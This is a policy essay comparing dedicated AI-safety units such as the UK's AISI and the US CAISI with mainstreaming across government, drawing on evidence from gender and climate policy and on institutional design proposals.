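CAISI had little influence over the decisions about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, imposed export controls on both. CAISI's staff seem to have tested a model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among people who had influence with the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles and treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to restore access. CAISI played a similarly small part when the administration delayed and then approved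 OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Transformer relied partly on two unnamed sources to describe CAISI's current role. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI safety research, so its reporters may be inclined to think that CAISI deserves more influence. But the removals and the halt to publication don't depend on their opinion. The claim that evaluations had little effect is harder to establish, because officials may have read them and still decided on other grounds.

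### An authorised budget and a statute

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill by Jay Obernolte to put the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would codify CAISI's existing work and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money each year and could provide less.

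Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know what the center needed. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a procedural rule that prevents a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the House appropriators, which was $20 million. Both explanations can be true, since the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also said that he supported a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. That cap might matter as much as the budget, because the center's main asset is a few dozen specialists.

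The support was unusually wide. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a hearing in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", and OpenAI also asked for more money for it. By the end of the year, the center had still received no additional regular funding.

The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or into an agency of its own within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed sending it to the departments of Energy, State or War. They argue that the Commerce Department exists to promote growth, which can conflict with safety, while the Energy Department has national security expertise and supercomputers. Congress took a similar approach to nuclear power in 1974, when it separated promotion from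 regulation. But AISI sits in a department with a similar interest in growth and hasn't suffered the same treatment, so the choice of department can't be the whole problem. A move would also take up the center's time and probably lead some of its staff to leave.

A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, take the center out of NIST, and have it license private auditors. Developers would be required to use these auditors but would not have to follow their advice. The draft lost the support of most Democrats because it would also override many state AI laws, and its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

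In December 2026 the center is still operating under another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 24 November it released draft guidance for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the extra ability an AI system gives its user. As of early November, though, it wasn't publishing its assessments of particular models.

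Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration will alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more prominence and money.

As of late November, Congress hadn't settled its spending totals for fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Obernolte's bill will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it. Lofgren, the committee's likely next chair, could revive it with a higher figure. The companies that signed the White House accord in September have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The Super Intelligence Force,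 not the center, has been discussing next steps with them.

### Europe's safety unit has the legal powers

The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024 and planned for about 140 staff in five units, one of them for AI safety. That unit works on the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's AI Act gives the Commission legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of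 €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, about twenty times AISI's annual spending.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Act delayed enforcement until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, developers could sign a voluntary code that describes how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show whether it will use them against a large American company, especially when the US government objects to European technology rules.

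The unit isn't independent. It has no legal existence apart from the Commission, and its head reports through the AI Office and a larger directorate to the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, who is also responsible for making Europe more competitive in the field. Other units in the same office promote AI research and adoption. The old Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mix of duties. Hiring is also difficult, because EU pay scales and recruitment procedures weren't designed to compete with AI companies for staff.

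### The network that dropped "safety"

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with the United States as chair. Its members have run joint tests, partly to find out whether institutes using the same method get the same result. At first they often didn't, because small differences in how testers set up a model can change its score.

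In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over its coordination. Dropping "safety" and "institutes" from the name made it easier for the United States to stay, and the technical work could continue under either name. But "measurement" refers to a method rather than a danger, so a network with that name could study only the accuracy of translation software without breaking any commitment.

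The network has no inspectors or powers, and it depends on what national institutes contribute. Its members have done more than the network to help spread the institute model. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute in 2026.

### Why AISI has done better

Neither AISI nor CAISI has a statute, so the lack of one can't explain the difference between them. The White House removed CAISI's head and silenced the center without closing it. Lewis found that agencies with a statute close less often, but a statute prevents what happened to CAISI only if it fixes how the head is appointed and requires publication.

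Money explains part of the gap. AISI has six to nine times CAISI's budget, so it can test more models, build networks like Zero Energy and pay for outside research. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and list none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported findings privately. More importantly, a larger budget wouldn't have kept Burns in his job or included CAISI's staff in the discussions when Wiles and Bessent were deciding what to do about Mythos.

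Congress gave the institute only $10 million for fiscal 2024, when Biden was president and his officials were promoting it abroad. So Trump's dislike of his predecessor's policies can explain the silence, but not why the institute started small.

Political backing fits the timing of events better. Britain's institute also went through a change of governing party, in July 2024, but Labour agreed with its purpose and gave it more money. Trump's officials inherited an institute from a policy they had promised to end. They kept it because testing helped them on national security, but limited it when its work touched companies and people they were fighting over. CAISI had supporters in both parties, the industry and the president's science office who could praise it at hearings, but none of them made the final decision on Mythos.

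The effect of connections is harder to separate from that of backing, because a prime minister who values a unit will also take advisers from it. CAISI's new access to the White House is a rough test of whether access helps without backing. If the center starts publishing again or gets more money, that would suggest access helped. Neither had happened when the Associated Press reported the arrangement in November, but the arrangement was still very new.

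AISI has also had an easier job. Britain has few frontier developers of its own, and its government hasn't had to decide whether to stop a product worth billions of dollars to its most important companies. American officials faced that decision at least twice in 2026. British ministers have so far had to give up little to listen to AISI, and its influence may prove weaker than it looks once a finding threatens a large investment in Britain.

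The difference is probably mainly due to political backing, which seems to reach a unit through personal connections, and money is probably both a cause and a result of the difference. This conclusion rests on two cases. The available evidence is about tests, staff and influence, so it doesn't show whether either institute has made a catastrophe less likely.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

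OpenAI tried to ring-fence computing power for safety research within the company. In July 2023 it set up a team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

That wording fixed the amount as of July 2023, so it wouldn't grow with OpenAI's computing power. If that power quadrupled, the promised amount would be only 5% of the total, and OpenAI could still keep its promise. OpenAI also didn't publish a schedule or report how much the team had used, so outsiders had no figures to check like the Coast Guard's yearly hours.

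Sutskever lost his seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, after joining a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive. He and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it and moved the remaining members into its other research groups, where safety was to be part of everyone's work.

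## How far do lessons from gender and climate carry over to AI?

The AI record covers only about three years, so the case for either mainstreaming or ring-fencing still relies heavily on evidence from gender and climate policy. Some of that experience transfers well and some hardly at all, mostly because a few companies make frontier AI and the catastrophe that governments want to prevent has not happened yet.

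### A few developers, many possible victims

Almost all public programmes affect women and men, and almost all use energy. No central office could follow them all, which was the best argument for making gender and climate everyone's job. Frontier AI comes from far fewer sources. California's law covers perhaps five to eight companies, and one well-staffed unit could get to know each of them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) adds that a rule on computing power would reach almost every use of AI. It also argues that AI is not too varied to govern as one subject, since many countries have ministries for energy and the environment, which have fuzzy boundaries too.

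The comparison holds much better for preparing for AI's harms than for controlling its developers. If someone uses a model to attack water companies or make a pathogen, utilities, hospitals and border officials will have to cope, and a unit that tests models can't prepare them all. The failure of general duties in aid agencies is weak evidence about how to control developers, but it suggests that preparation in the rest of government might also go badly.

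### Judging a model

Gender mainstreaming often failed because the people responsible for it didn't know the subject. In 2015 the Swedish government told an agency that evaluates business and innovation policy to promote gender equality through its work. Sjöö and Callerstig interviewed 17 people there, about half of its evaluators, for *The challenges in integrating horizontal perspectives in sectoral policy evaluation* (2023). Most of the agency's evaluators and managers were economists. Interviewees had trouble seeing where gender came into business programmes, and some thought independent evaluators shouldn't serve a political goal.

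AI risk will probably be harder to mainstream. An economist can learn the basics of gender analysis from a book and some coaching, but judging whether a frontier model would help someone make weapons takes rare skills, as well as access that only the developer can give.

The outlook for AI is less bleak for two reasons. First, Sjöö and Callerstig warn that some obstacles may be specific to gender, since many Swedes believe their country is already equal and organisations tend to give the subject low priority. An engineer asked to protect a power station from AI-run attacks is less likely to see the request as political. Second, most officials don't need to evaluate AI models themselves if specialists send them instructions specific enough to follow.

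### Counting what hasn't happened

Climate policy gained a lot from having emissions to count. Governments could copy its accounting for AI, but they would probably copy the worst part, which is counting a fixed share of a project's budget as climate spending. A ministry could label 40% of every cybersecurity contract as spending on catastrophic AI risk and report a large total. European auditors could challenge the EU's climate figures by asking whether a village square cuts emissions. Auditors of AI spending would find the labels much harder to check, because catastrophic AI risk has no measure as clear as emissions.

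Counting near misses may partly substitute for counting catastrophes. Suppose a country has 20 serious AI incidents a year, such as agents breaking into networks without permission, and one in 200 of them would turn into a catastrophe. The annual risk is then about 10%. If officials halve the number of incidents, the drop will probably be visible within two or three years, whereas a drop in catastrophes might take decades to detect. But nobody knows the real ratio, and it could shift with each new model. Developers also report most incidents themselves, and an office that earns credit for a falling count has little reason to look for more.

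### Who presses the cause

Women's movements and climate groups kept up pressure when officials lost interest. The closest equivalents for AI showed their strength in the US midterm elections of November 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a group that wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million by its own count, and that ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. One was Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law. A rival network, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million in favour of lighter rules, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, many of them in safe seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by all AI-focused groups at $72.3 million. That figure covers independent spending in federal records as of 6 November, so it may rise.

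Public First's backers include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. I can't think of a similar case in the women's movement, with a company paying for much of the protest against its own product. The funding could end if Anthropic's interests changed.

Public opinion is a broader source of pressure, but it mostly concerns issues other than catastrophic risk. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centers crucial to their congressional vote and another 33% called them a major factor, 56% in total. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the same 56% as a figure for AI and data centers together. Yet *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills 2026) quotes a Republican pollster who found that AI drove only 1% of votes, the lowest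 of any option. Both results can be right, because voters may agree that something was a major factor when a pollster names it and still pick the economy when they have to choose.

Local votes are easier to interpret. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 ballot contests. Climate groups helped make the issue prominent, and the president of the League of Conservation Voters said the issue helped Sherrod Brown win Ohio's Senate race. But those campaigns were largely about tax breaks and electricity bills. A law that did nothing about dangerous models could fully satisfy a voter who wanted a data center stopped for those reasons.

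Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the messages relate to their own lives. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

Some politicians connect the wider anger about AI to catastrophic risk. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would pause advanced AI development until Congress created a federal agency to protect the public. Climate campaigners also built support on more immediate grievances such as dirty air, so the same approach may work for AI. For now, though, a minister who neglected a catastrophic-risk unit would hear complaints from a few well-funded organisations but not from many voters.

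### Decades or months

Sweden committed to gender mainstreaming in 1994 but did not start its mainstreaming programme for government agencies until 2013. Only about 60 of some 340 agencies have taken part. AI is developing much faster, as AISI found when a model beat its Zero Energy network at the first attempt.

The Swedish delay came partly from asking people to rethink their own field, and not every AI duty requires that, as the tasks with deadlines in President Biden's order showed. Central bodies can be slow too, especially international ones. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto climate treaty took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, whereas the round of trade talks that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. A national unit is much quicker to set up, as Britain showed in 2023, so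 there is good reason to start with one even if the eventual goal is wider duties.

### What the older evidence can bear

The gender evaluations mostly cover aid agencies, which work through other governments and can't order them to change. An AI regulator with legal powers would not depend on goodwill in the same way. The evaluations also don't cover agencies that had never commissioned one, including the African Development Bank, which published Risby and Todd's synthesis.

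Few of the studies have a comparison group, and governments don't choose at random which concerns get a unit. Suppose 50 governments have leaders who care about a problem and 50 have leaders who don't. The first 50 all create units and succeed 60% of the time, while the others create none and succeed 20% of the time. Governments with units succeed three times as often, even if their leaders would have done just as well without them. Units can also look less effective than they are, because governments often set them up after ordinary departments have failed at something difficult. The climate and disaster cases have the same problem, and nobody knows how large either bias is.

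### Do concerns compete for attention?

The case for ring-fencing assumes that attention is scarce and that other concerns will take it from catastrophic risk. Critics of AI safety make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction takes attention from bias, job losses and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The participants were American, except in the second experiment, where half were British.

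Participants were assigned to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. They then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The p-values, adjusted for the large number of tests, indicate how easily chance alone could produce a difference at least that large.

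| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1, p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2, p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2, p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only the drop in Study 2 supports the critics, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still thought immediate harms were more likely.

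This is good evidence that a few headlines don't push one worry out of people's minds. It is much weaker evidence about budgets, because participants rated each harm separately and could give all of them a nine, whereas a minister with £100 million can't give £90 million to each of two programmes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

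The published result also tests the opposite effect from the one that matters for ring-fencing. A government deciding whether to protect work on catastrophic risk needs to know whether immediate harms crowd it out. If voters consistently find immediate harms more likely, elected politicians have a reason to put those harms first, regardless of the headlines.

Competition between AI concerns probably depends on whether total resources are growing. When AI gets more money, several concerns can gain at once, as they did in Britain's security package of October 2026. But officials' working hours and the time a cabinet has for AI don't grow. I expect little competition in public opinion, some over budgets and a lot over senior people's time, but only the prediction about public opinion has been properly tested.

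### When integration isn't worth the cost

In *The expediency of policy integration*, Candel (2021) disputes the assumption, common among advocates of mainstreaming, that more of it is better. He defines policy integration as getting several departments to align their goals and measures around a shared problem, which is what mainstreaming tries to do. It can remove duplication and force departments to settle conflicts, and he cites Brazil's Zero Hunger programme as an apparent success. But many attempts never get beyond symbolic commitments. Integration also takes staff and money from other work, and closer integration around one issue often means weaker integration around another. Governments also have good reasons for specialising, and some overlap between agencies can help them notice and manage shocks.

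Candel proposes that a government check two conditions before it tries mainstreaming. It needs capacity, meaning skills, money, information and ways for departments to work together, and it needs leadership from people willing to put the shared goal first when it conflicts with another. He expects a government with leadership but little capacity to produce ambitious strategies and few real changes. If it has capacity but no leadership, he expects departments to set up committees and share information until the goal conflicts with something they care about more. He thinks leadership is more often missing.

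For AI, many departments probably lack both leadership and capacity. Britain's 2023 plan to leave AI to existing regulators looks like Candel's case of leadership without capacity, since ministers announced principles before most regulators had the specialists to apply them. By Candel's test, a government in that position should give new duties only to the few departments that already do related work.

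Candel admits that the evidence for his two conditions is scarce and anecdotal. His earlier review, *Holy Grail or inflated expectations?* (2017), also found little evidence that integrated strategies produce better outcomes. He doesn't conclude that governments should avoid them, and warns that failing to integrate can be dangerous when a problem is potentially destructive.

### One body for the world?

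Cihon and colleagues examine a similar choice at the international level. They use "centralised" to mean that one global institution has authority over an issue, which isn't the same as ring-fencing. A world AI organisation that handled everything from copyright to autonomous weapons would be centralised, but catastrophic risk could lose attention there, as gender equality did in aid agencies.

A central body could spare countries the cost of attending many separate meetings and hiring scarce experts for each. It could also stop treaties from working against one another. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty dedicated to protecting the ozone layer, did that well but made climate change worse by encouraging industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to correct this.

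But a central institution may be slow to create and hard to change, and a company would need to influence only one body. If it failed publicly, governments might be reluctant to try again. Cihon and his co-authors call locking in a bad design "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also expect a trade-off between broad membership and strict rules. Since then, the AI summits have gained signatories while their language on severe risk has become vaguer, which fits that pattern, though there were other reasons too.

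They cautiously favour a well-designed body with a limited, coherent set of issues, and suggest watching whether existing institutions fill the gaps on their own. They also discuss negotiating separate agreements on narrow subjects, so that powerful countries can join some without accepting a complete package. That would suit catastrophic risk, but the most powerful countries can still refuse. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, and the United States blocked it at the G7 the following year.

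## Which arrangements protect a priority without isolating it?

A national government can shape its own institutions more freely than countries can negotiate a world body, and it has options besides a single dedicated unit or a duty on everybody. It can write a priority into law, reserve money for it, give a unit the right to be consulted, place specialists in other departments, publish scores or bring in auditors. Governments have tried all of these, with mixed results. The OECD's summary of the gender evaluations warned against relying on one or two measures, particularly the easy ones, and found no donor that had kept up a full set.

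### Law and money

Agencies established by statute close less often, but a statute doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen to them. Transformer noted in July 2026 that nobody in the US government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The House bill to write CAISI into law might help it recruit, but it wouldn't have got CAISI staff into the meetings about Mythos.

A law protects a priority better when it puts a duty on other agencies and lets outsiders enforce it. Biber compares two American examples. The White House budget office reviews agencies' regulations for economic efficiency, and the president enforces its decisions. Enforcement takes up the president's time and presumably lasts only as long as the president cares. Under the Endangered Species Act, private groups can sue an agency that ignores the wildlife experts. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, but they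 can continue under a president who dislikes the Act.

Reserved money needs a rule about how it grows. After five years of 3% inflation, a fixed £10 million a year buys only what £8.6 million buys today, and OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research had a similar flaw. A share of a larger budget grows with that budget, but it gives officials a reason to relabel other spending, as the European Commission did with village squares. A minimum number of filled specialist posts is probably harder to fake, because an auditor can count the people. In Lewis's data, a separate budget line made little difference to whether a unit survived, so the main reason to reserve money is what a unit can do with it while it exists.

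### A right to be consulted

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) lists the ways the US Congress makes one agency listen to another, from weakest to strongest.

| What the deciding agency has to do | American example |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but it may ask for advice | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), when it registers a pesticide |
| Ask before it acts | Any federal agency whose project might harm an endangered species |
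| Publish the advice and its own reply | The EPA, when it writes pesticide rules and the agriculture or health secretary comments within 30 days |
| Follow the advice unless it conflicts with the law | The energy regulator, when it licenses a dam |
| Get the other agency's agreement | The Interior Department, which needs the EPA's consent to its rules on coal-mining waste |

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses non-federal hydropower dams for up to 50 years at a time. Its main concern was energy when Congress passed the Electric Consumers Protection Act of 1986, which told it to give equal consideration to fish, wildlife and recreation. The act also gave fish and wildlife agencies the right to recommend conditions for each licence. The commission has to try to settle any disagreement with these agencies. If it still rejects a recommendation, it has to publish findings that explain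 why the recommendation would conflict with its legal duties.

*Public Agencies As Lobbyists* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2005) argues that Congress can get an agency to take a neglected duty seriously by empowering other agencies to lobby it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydropower dams, could easily ignore wildlife agencies until a 1986 law strengthened their role. After that, ignoring one took staff time and a written justification that a court might reject. The wildlife agencies also monitored individual dams, which Congress had no time to do.

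*Testing theories of agency behavior* (Moore, Maclin and Kershner, 2001) found that the 1986 Act substantially changed the commission's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had mixed effects. The study covered 933 recommendations on 72 dams that the commission relicensed between 1980 and 1996. Kosnik's *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process* used nearly 500 licences from 1983 to 2005 and also found that legislative and institutional constraints had by far the largest influence.

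This is some of the best evidence for any of the devices, because it covers many similar decisions before and after a change in the law. But Moore and his colleagues found that the Act also changed how many recommendations the wildlife agencies made, so the earlier and later requests may not be comparable. Both studies also measure the commission's decisions rather than whether the fish returned, which a licence condition doesn't guarantee.

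The wildlife agencies had their own staff, laws and expertise, so the arrangement combined a dedicated unit with a duty on generalist agencies to consult it. AISI has the expertise but no right to be consulted. If Britain required any department that buys or licenses a powerful AI system to consult AISI first and publish its reasons for rejecting any advice, AISI would depend less on its allies in government.

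A right to be consulted can also overwhelm the unit that holds it. If ten ministries each sent a unit 40 plans a year, and each plan took three days to check, the work would take 1,200 working days a year, or more than five full-time staff. The rule would need a threshold, and someone would have to stop ministries from describing their projects as just below it.

### Specialists in other departments

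Written advice often arrives after a ministry has decided, while a specialist who works there can hear about a plan when it is still a draft. The OECD's summary recommended placing gender specialists both at headquarters and in country offices, with the budget and mandate to influence how staff design projects. The Asian Development Bank's locally recruited specialists have come closest to succeeding.

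Informal contacts between departments can also help protect a priority without isolating it. Freeman and Rossi describe a group of American officials from several departments who had met over lunch for 25 years to swap expertise and compare problems. Freeman and Rossi credit the group's success to its informality and long life, so a government would struggle to create a similar group on demand.

If secondees report mainly to their old unit, colleagues in the ministry may treat them as inspectors. If they report mainly to the ministry, it can gradually give them other work, as happened to many gender focal points. No study in the gender or climate record compares the two reporting arrangements, so choosing between them is a matter of judgement.

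### The UN's scorecard

In 1997, the UN's Economic and Social Council asked for a way to hold agencies accountable for gender mainstreaming, and in 2012 the agencies' chief executives endorsed the UN System-wide Action Plan, or UN-SWAP. Each agency rates itself against a common set of indicators covering areas such as leadership, staffing, spending and training. The plan began with 15 indicators, and a revised version with 17 came into use in 2018.

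The scorecard did bring some improvement, according to *Guidance on Evaluating Institutional Gender Mainstreaming* (2018) by UNEG, the UN's network of evaluation offices. Evaluators had paid steadily more attention to gender equality since reporting on that indicator began in 2013, and about 80% of agencies reported having a gender policy by the 2016 round. A head of agency can order these changes, and a published rating gives the head a reason to.

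The scorecard has not shown whether women benefited. Its original version mostly covered internal processes. UNEG said in 2018 that the UN still needed more evidence on how strong mainstreaming inside an agency relates to results outside it, and that some agencies treated the work as "box ticking" and did the minimum. An agency has to commission an evaluation of its gender work to earn the top rating for evaluation, but that rating doesn't guarantee that the findings are good. The revised indicators also cover results, but UNEG's figures predate their use.

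Agencies also score themselves, and UNEG wanted outside evaluations partly to check those scores. UN Women led the scorecard's development, so its proposed merger with the UN's population fund could also affect the body best placed to question the ratings.

A scorecard on catastrophic AI risk would work best with items that someone other than the ministry being scored can verify, such as whether it answered the AI unit's advice within 30 days. Whether it has "integrated AI risk into its culture" is a poor item, because almost any ministry could claim that it had.

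### Independent audit

Auditors can expose generous self-assessment, as the European Court of Auditors did with the EU's climate spending, but they usually can't make anyone act. Britain's Climate Change Committee has more influence because ministers have to respond to its advice on carbon budgets.

AI also changes faster than most audits are completed. The European auditors reported in 2022 on a budget period that ended in 2020. That delay is tolerable for farm payments, but developers would probably have replaced a frontier model long before a similar report on it appeared. An AI auditor would do better to examine testing while it is under way, for example by checking whether a unit received the access it asked for and what happened to its warnings.

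### Three lines of defence for Britain

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, combined several of these devices. The proposal came from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute during the Covid-19 pandemic, and it borrowed a method that banks and other companies use to manage risk. It has three parts:

- Eight small risk units inside departments, with 24 posts in all, would manage particular dangers from day to day. They would cost about £2.1 million a year.
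- A chief risk officer, with an office of 11 including the officer, would assign each risk to a minister, check departments' plans and train staff. This would cost about £1 million a year.
- A legally independent institute with 13 staff would audit the system and advise the chief risk officer, also for about £1 million a year.

Ord put these running costs at £4.12 million a year and added a £4.14 million fund for the first improvements. The total of £8.26 million is an eighth of AISI's present annual budget, though AISI does expensive technical testing that Ord's staff would not do.

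Under the proposal, the units "must be completely embedded in their departments" so that they are not isolated, and their colleagues must not see them as outposts of the central office. The chief risk officer would answer to the head of the civil service and also to an oversight committee chaired by the head of the independent institute. This second reporting line is meant to give the officer independence.

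Under that second reporting line, the institute would recommend improvements, oversee the official who carries them out and then audit the result. It would therefore have some reason to judge its own recommendations leniently.

The posts are also oddly distributed. Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years, and a one in ten chance of one caused by AI that doesn't share human aims. On those estimates, which many experts dispute, AI accounts for more than half of the risk. Yet only five of the 48 posts would deal solely with AI: three in a departmental unit, one in the central office and one at the institute. The separate fund would partly correct this, because more than half of its money would go to AI. It would pay for 16 AI posts across the government and six experts to track the field's progress.

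### A larger CAISI

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, puts much more weight on a single dedicated unit. It proposes expanding CAISI into "CAISI+" while keeping it inside the Commerce Department. The center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, for a five-year total of $490 million to $1.05 billion if it reached full size immediately.

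Much of the setup money would pay for a secure facility, cut off from the internet, where staff could examine a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The memo cites an estimate that testing would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 16,000 for training one of Meta's models. Securing the facility would be harder than equipping it, because it would have to prevent theft by hostile governments, and the memo warns that no existing data centre is safe enough. There would be 80 to 150 technical staff, hired under special rules, who could run less sensitive tests on the Energy Department's computers.

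To avoid isolating the center, the plan would make its director, by law, the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put threat assessments into the president's daily intelligence briefing, call emergency meetings of senior officials and issue formal warnings. Congress would authorise the center for five years and fund it over several years through its own budget line. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would review it after three years.

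Some of the memo's proposals would have helped in 2026. A director with a legal right to call a meeting could have got CAISI into the discussions about Mythos, and the required annual reports to Congress would have made it harder for the administration to keep its assessments private. But the memo doesn't propose a fixed term for the director, so the White House could still have removed Collin Burns after four days. It also doesn't require anyone to answer a warning, and it relies for much of the coordination on formal agreements between agencies, which Freeman and Rossi point out courts generally can't enforce.

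The House's $20 million a year is less than a third of the memo's lowest running cost. The memo also leaves out a legal duty to reply, which Congress could add at very little cost.

### Fifty posts

Suppose a mid-sized country pays for 50 posts on catastrophic AI risk. It could put everyone in one unit, or put five people in each of ten ministries. It could also keep 35 in a unit and second the other 15 to the ministries, with two in each of the five that have the most to do and one in each of the rest. Assume that testing a frontier model takes a team of 12 for four weeks, and that a unit needs at least ten other people for management, security and advice.

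| | 50 in one unit | Five in each of ten ministries | 35 in a unit, 15 seconded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models it can test at once | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Models it can test at once after a 20% cut shared evenly | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Posts that one hostile minister can stop | 50 | 5 | 35 to 50 |

A developer now gives the government a model a month before release, and the model can break into hospital networks.

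The single unit learns of the danger in time, but when it writes to the health ministry, nobody there knows its staff and a lawyer asks what authority it has. Some hospitals may hear about the danger only after the release.

With five people in each ministry, no ministry can run the test without borrowing staff from at least two others. The government will probably rely on the developer's account or a foreign institute instead. But the health ministry's staff know which hospitals use old software, so they can act quickly once they hear of the danger.

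In the split arrangement, staff seconded to the health ministry read the early results and start warning hospitals before the test has finished. However, the arrangement reduces the number of models the government can test at once from three to two.

Suppose a unit of 50 seconds 15 people to other ministries, where they do nothing except help the unit's work take effect. The secondments are worthwhile only if the remaining 35 achieve at least as much as 50 did, so the share of their work that other ministries use has to rise by a factor of at least 50/35, or about 1.4. If ministries used 40% of the unit's work before, they now have to use at least 57%. If they already used more than 70%, secondment can't make up for the smaller staff, because the share would have to rise above 100%. The gender units described by evaluators seem to have been far below 70%.

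Next, the finance ministry orders a 20% cut. The single unit visibly loses ten posts, and its head can tell parliament which tests will stop. If the posts are spread across ministries, each minister decides separately. Suppose four ministries leave all five of their posts empty and three others each move two people to different work. The government has then lost 26 specialists instead of the ten it planned to cut, and perhaps nobody adds up the total. Aid agencies lost gender specialists in much this way.

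In the split arrangement, the unit's head will be tempted to recall ten secondees to keep both testing teams, which would leave at least five ministries without a secondee. The budget law could prevent this by setting a minimum for each group, say 28 staff in the unit and 12 outside, but the country could then test only one model at a time.

Finally, suppose a minister who thinks the subject is a distraction takes over the ministry that houses the unit. The minister can dismiss the unit's head and stop publication, as American officials did to CAISI. The spread-out posts are much safer, because the minister can stop only five of them. They would be less safe from a hostile prime minister, who could tell ten ministries to drop the work without closing anything that journalists would notice.

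How well the split arrangement protects the priority depends on who pays the secondees. If the unit pays, the hostile minister can recall them and stop all 50 posts. If the host ministries pay, 15 people keep working, but their new employers can give them other duties. The finance ministry could pay them on fixed terms of two or three years, which would protect them from both the unit's minister and their hosts, though not from the finance minister.

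### Cost and blurred responsibility

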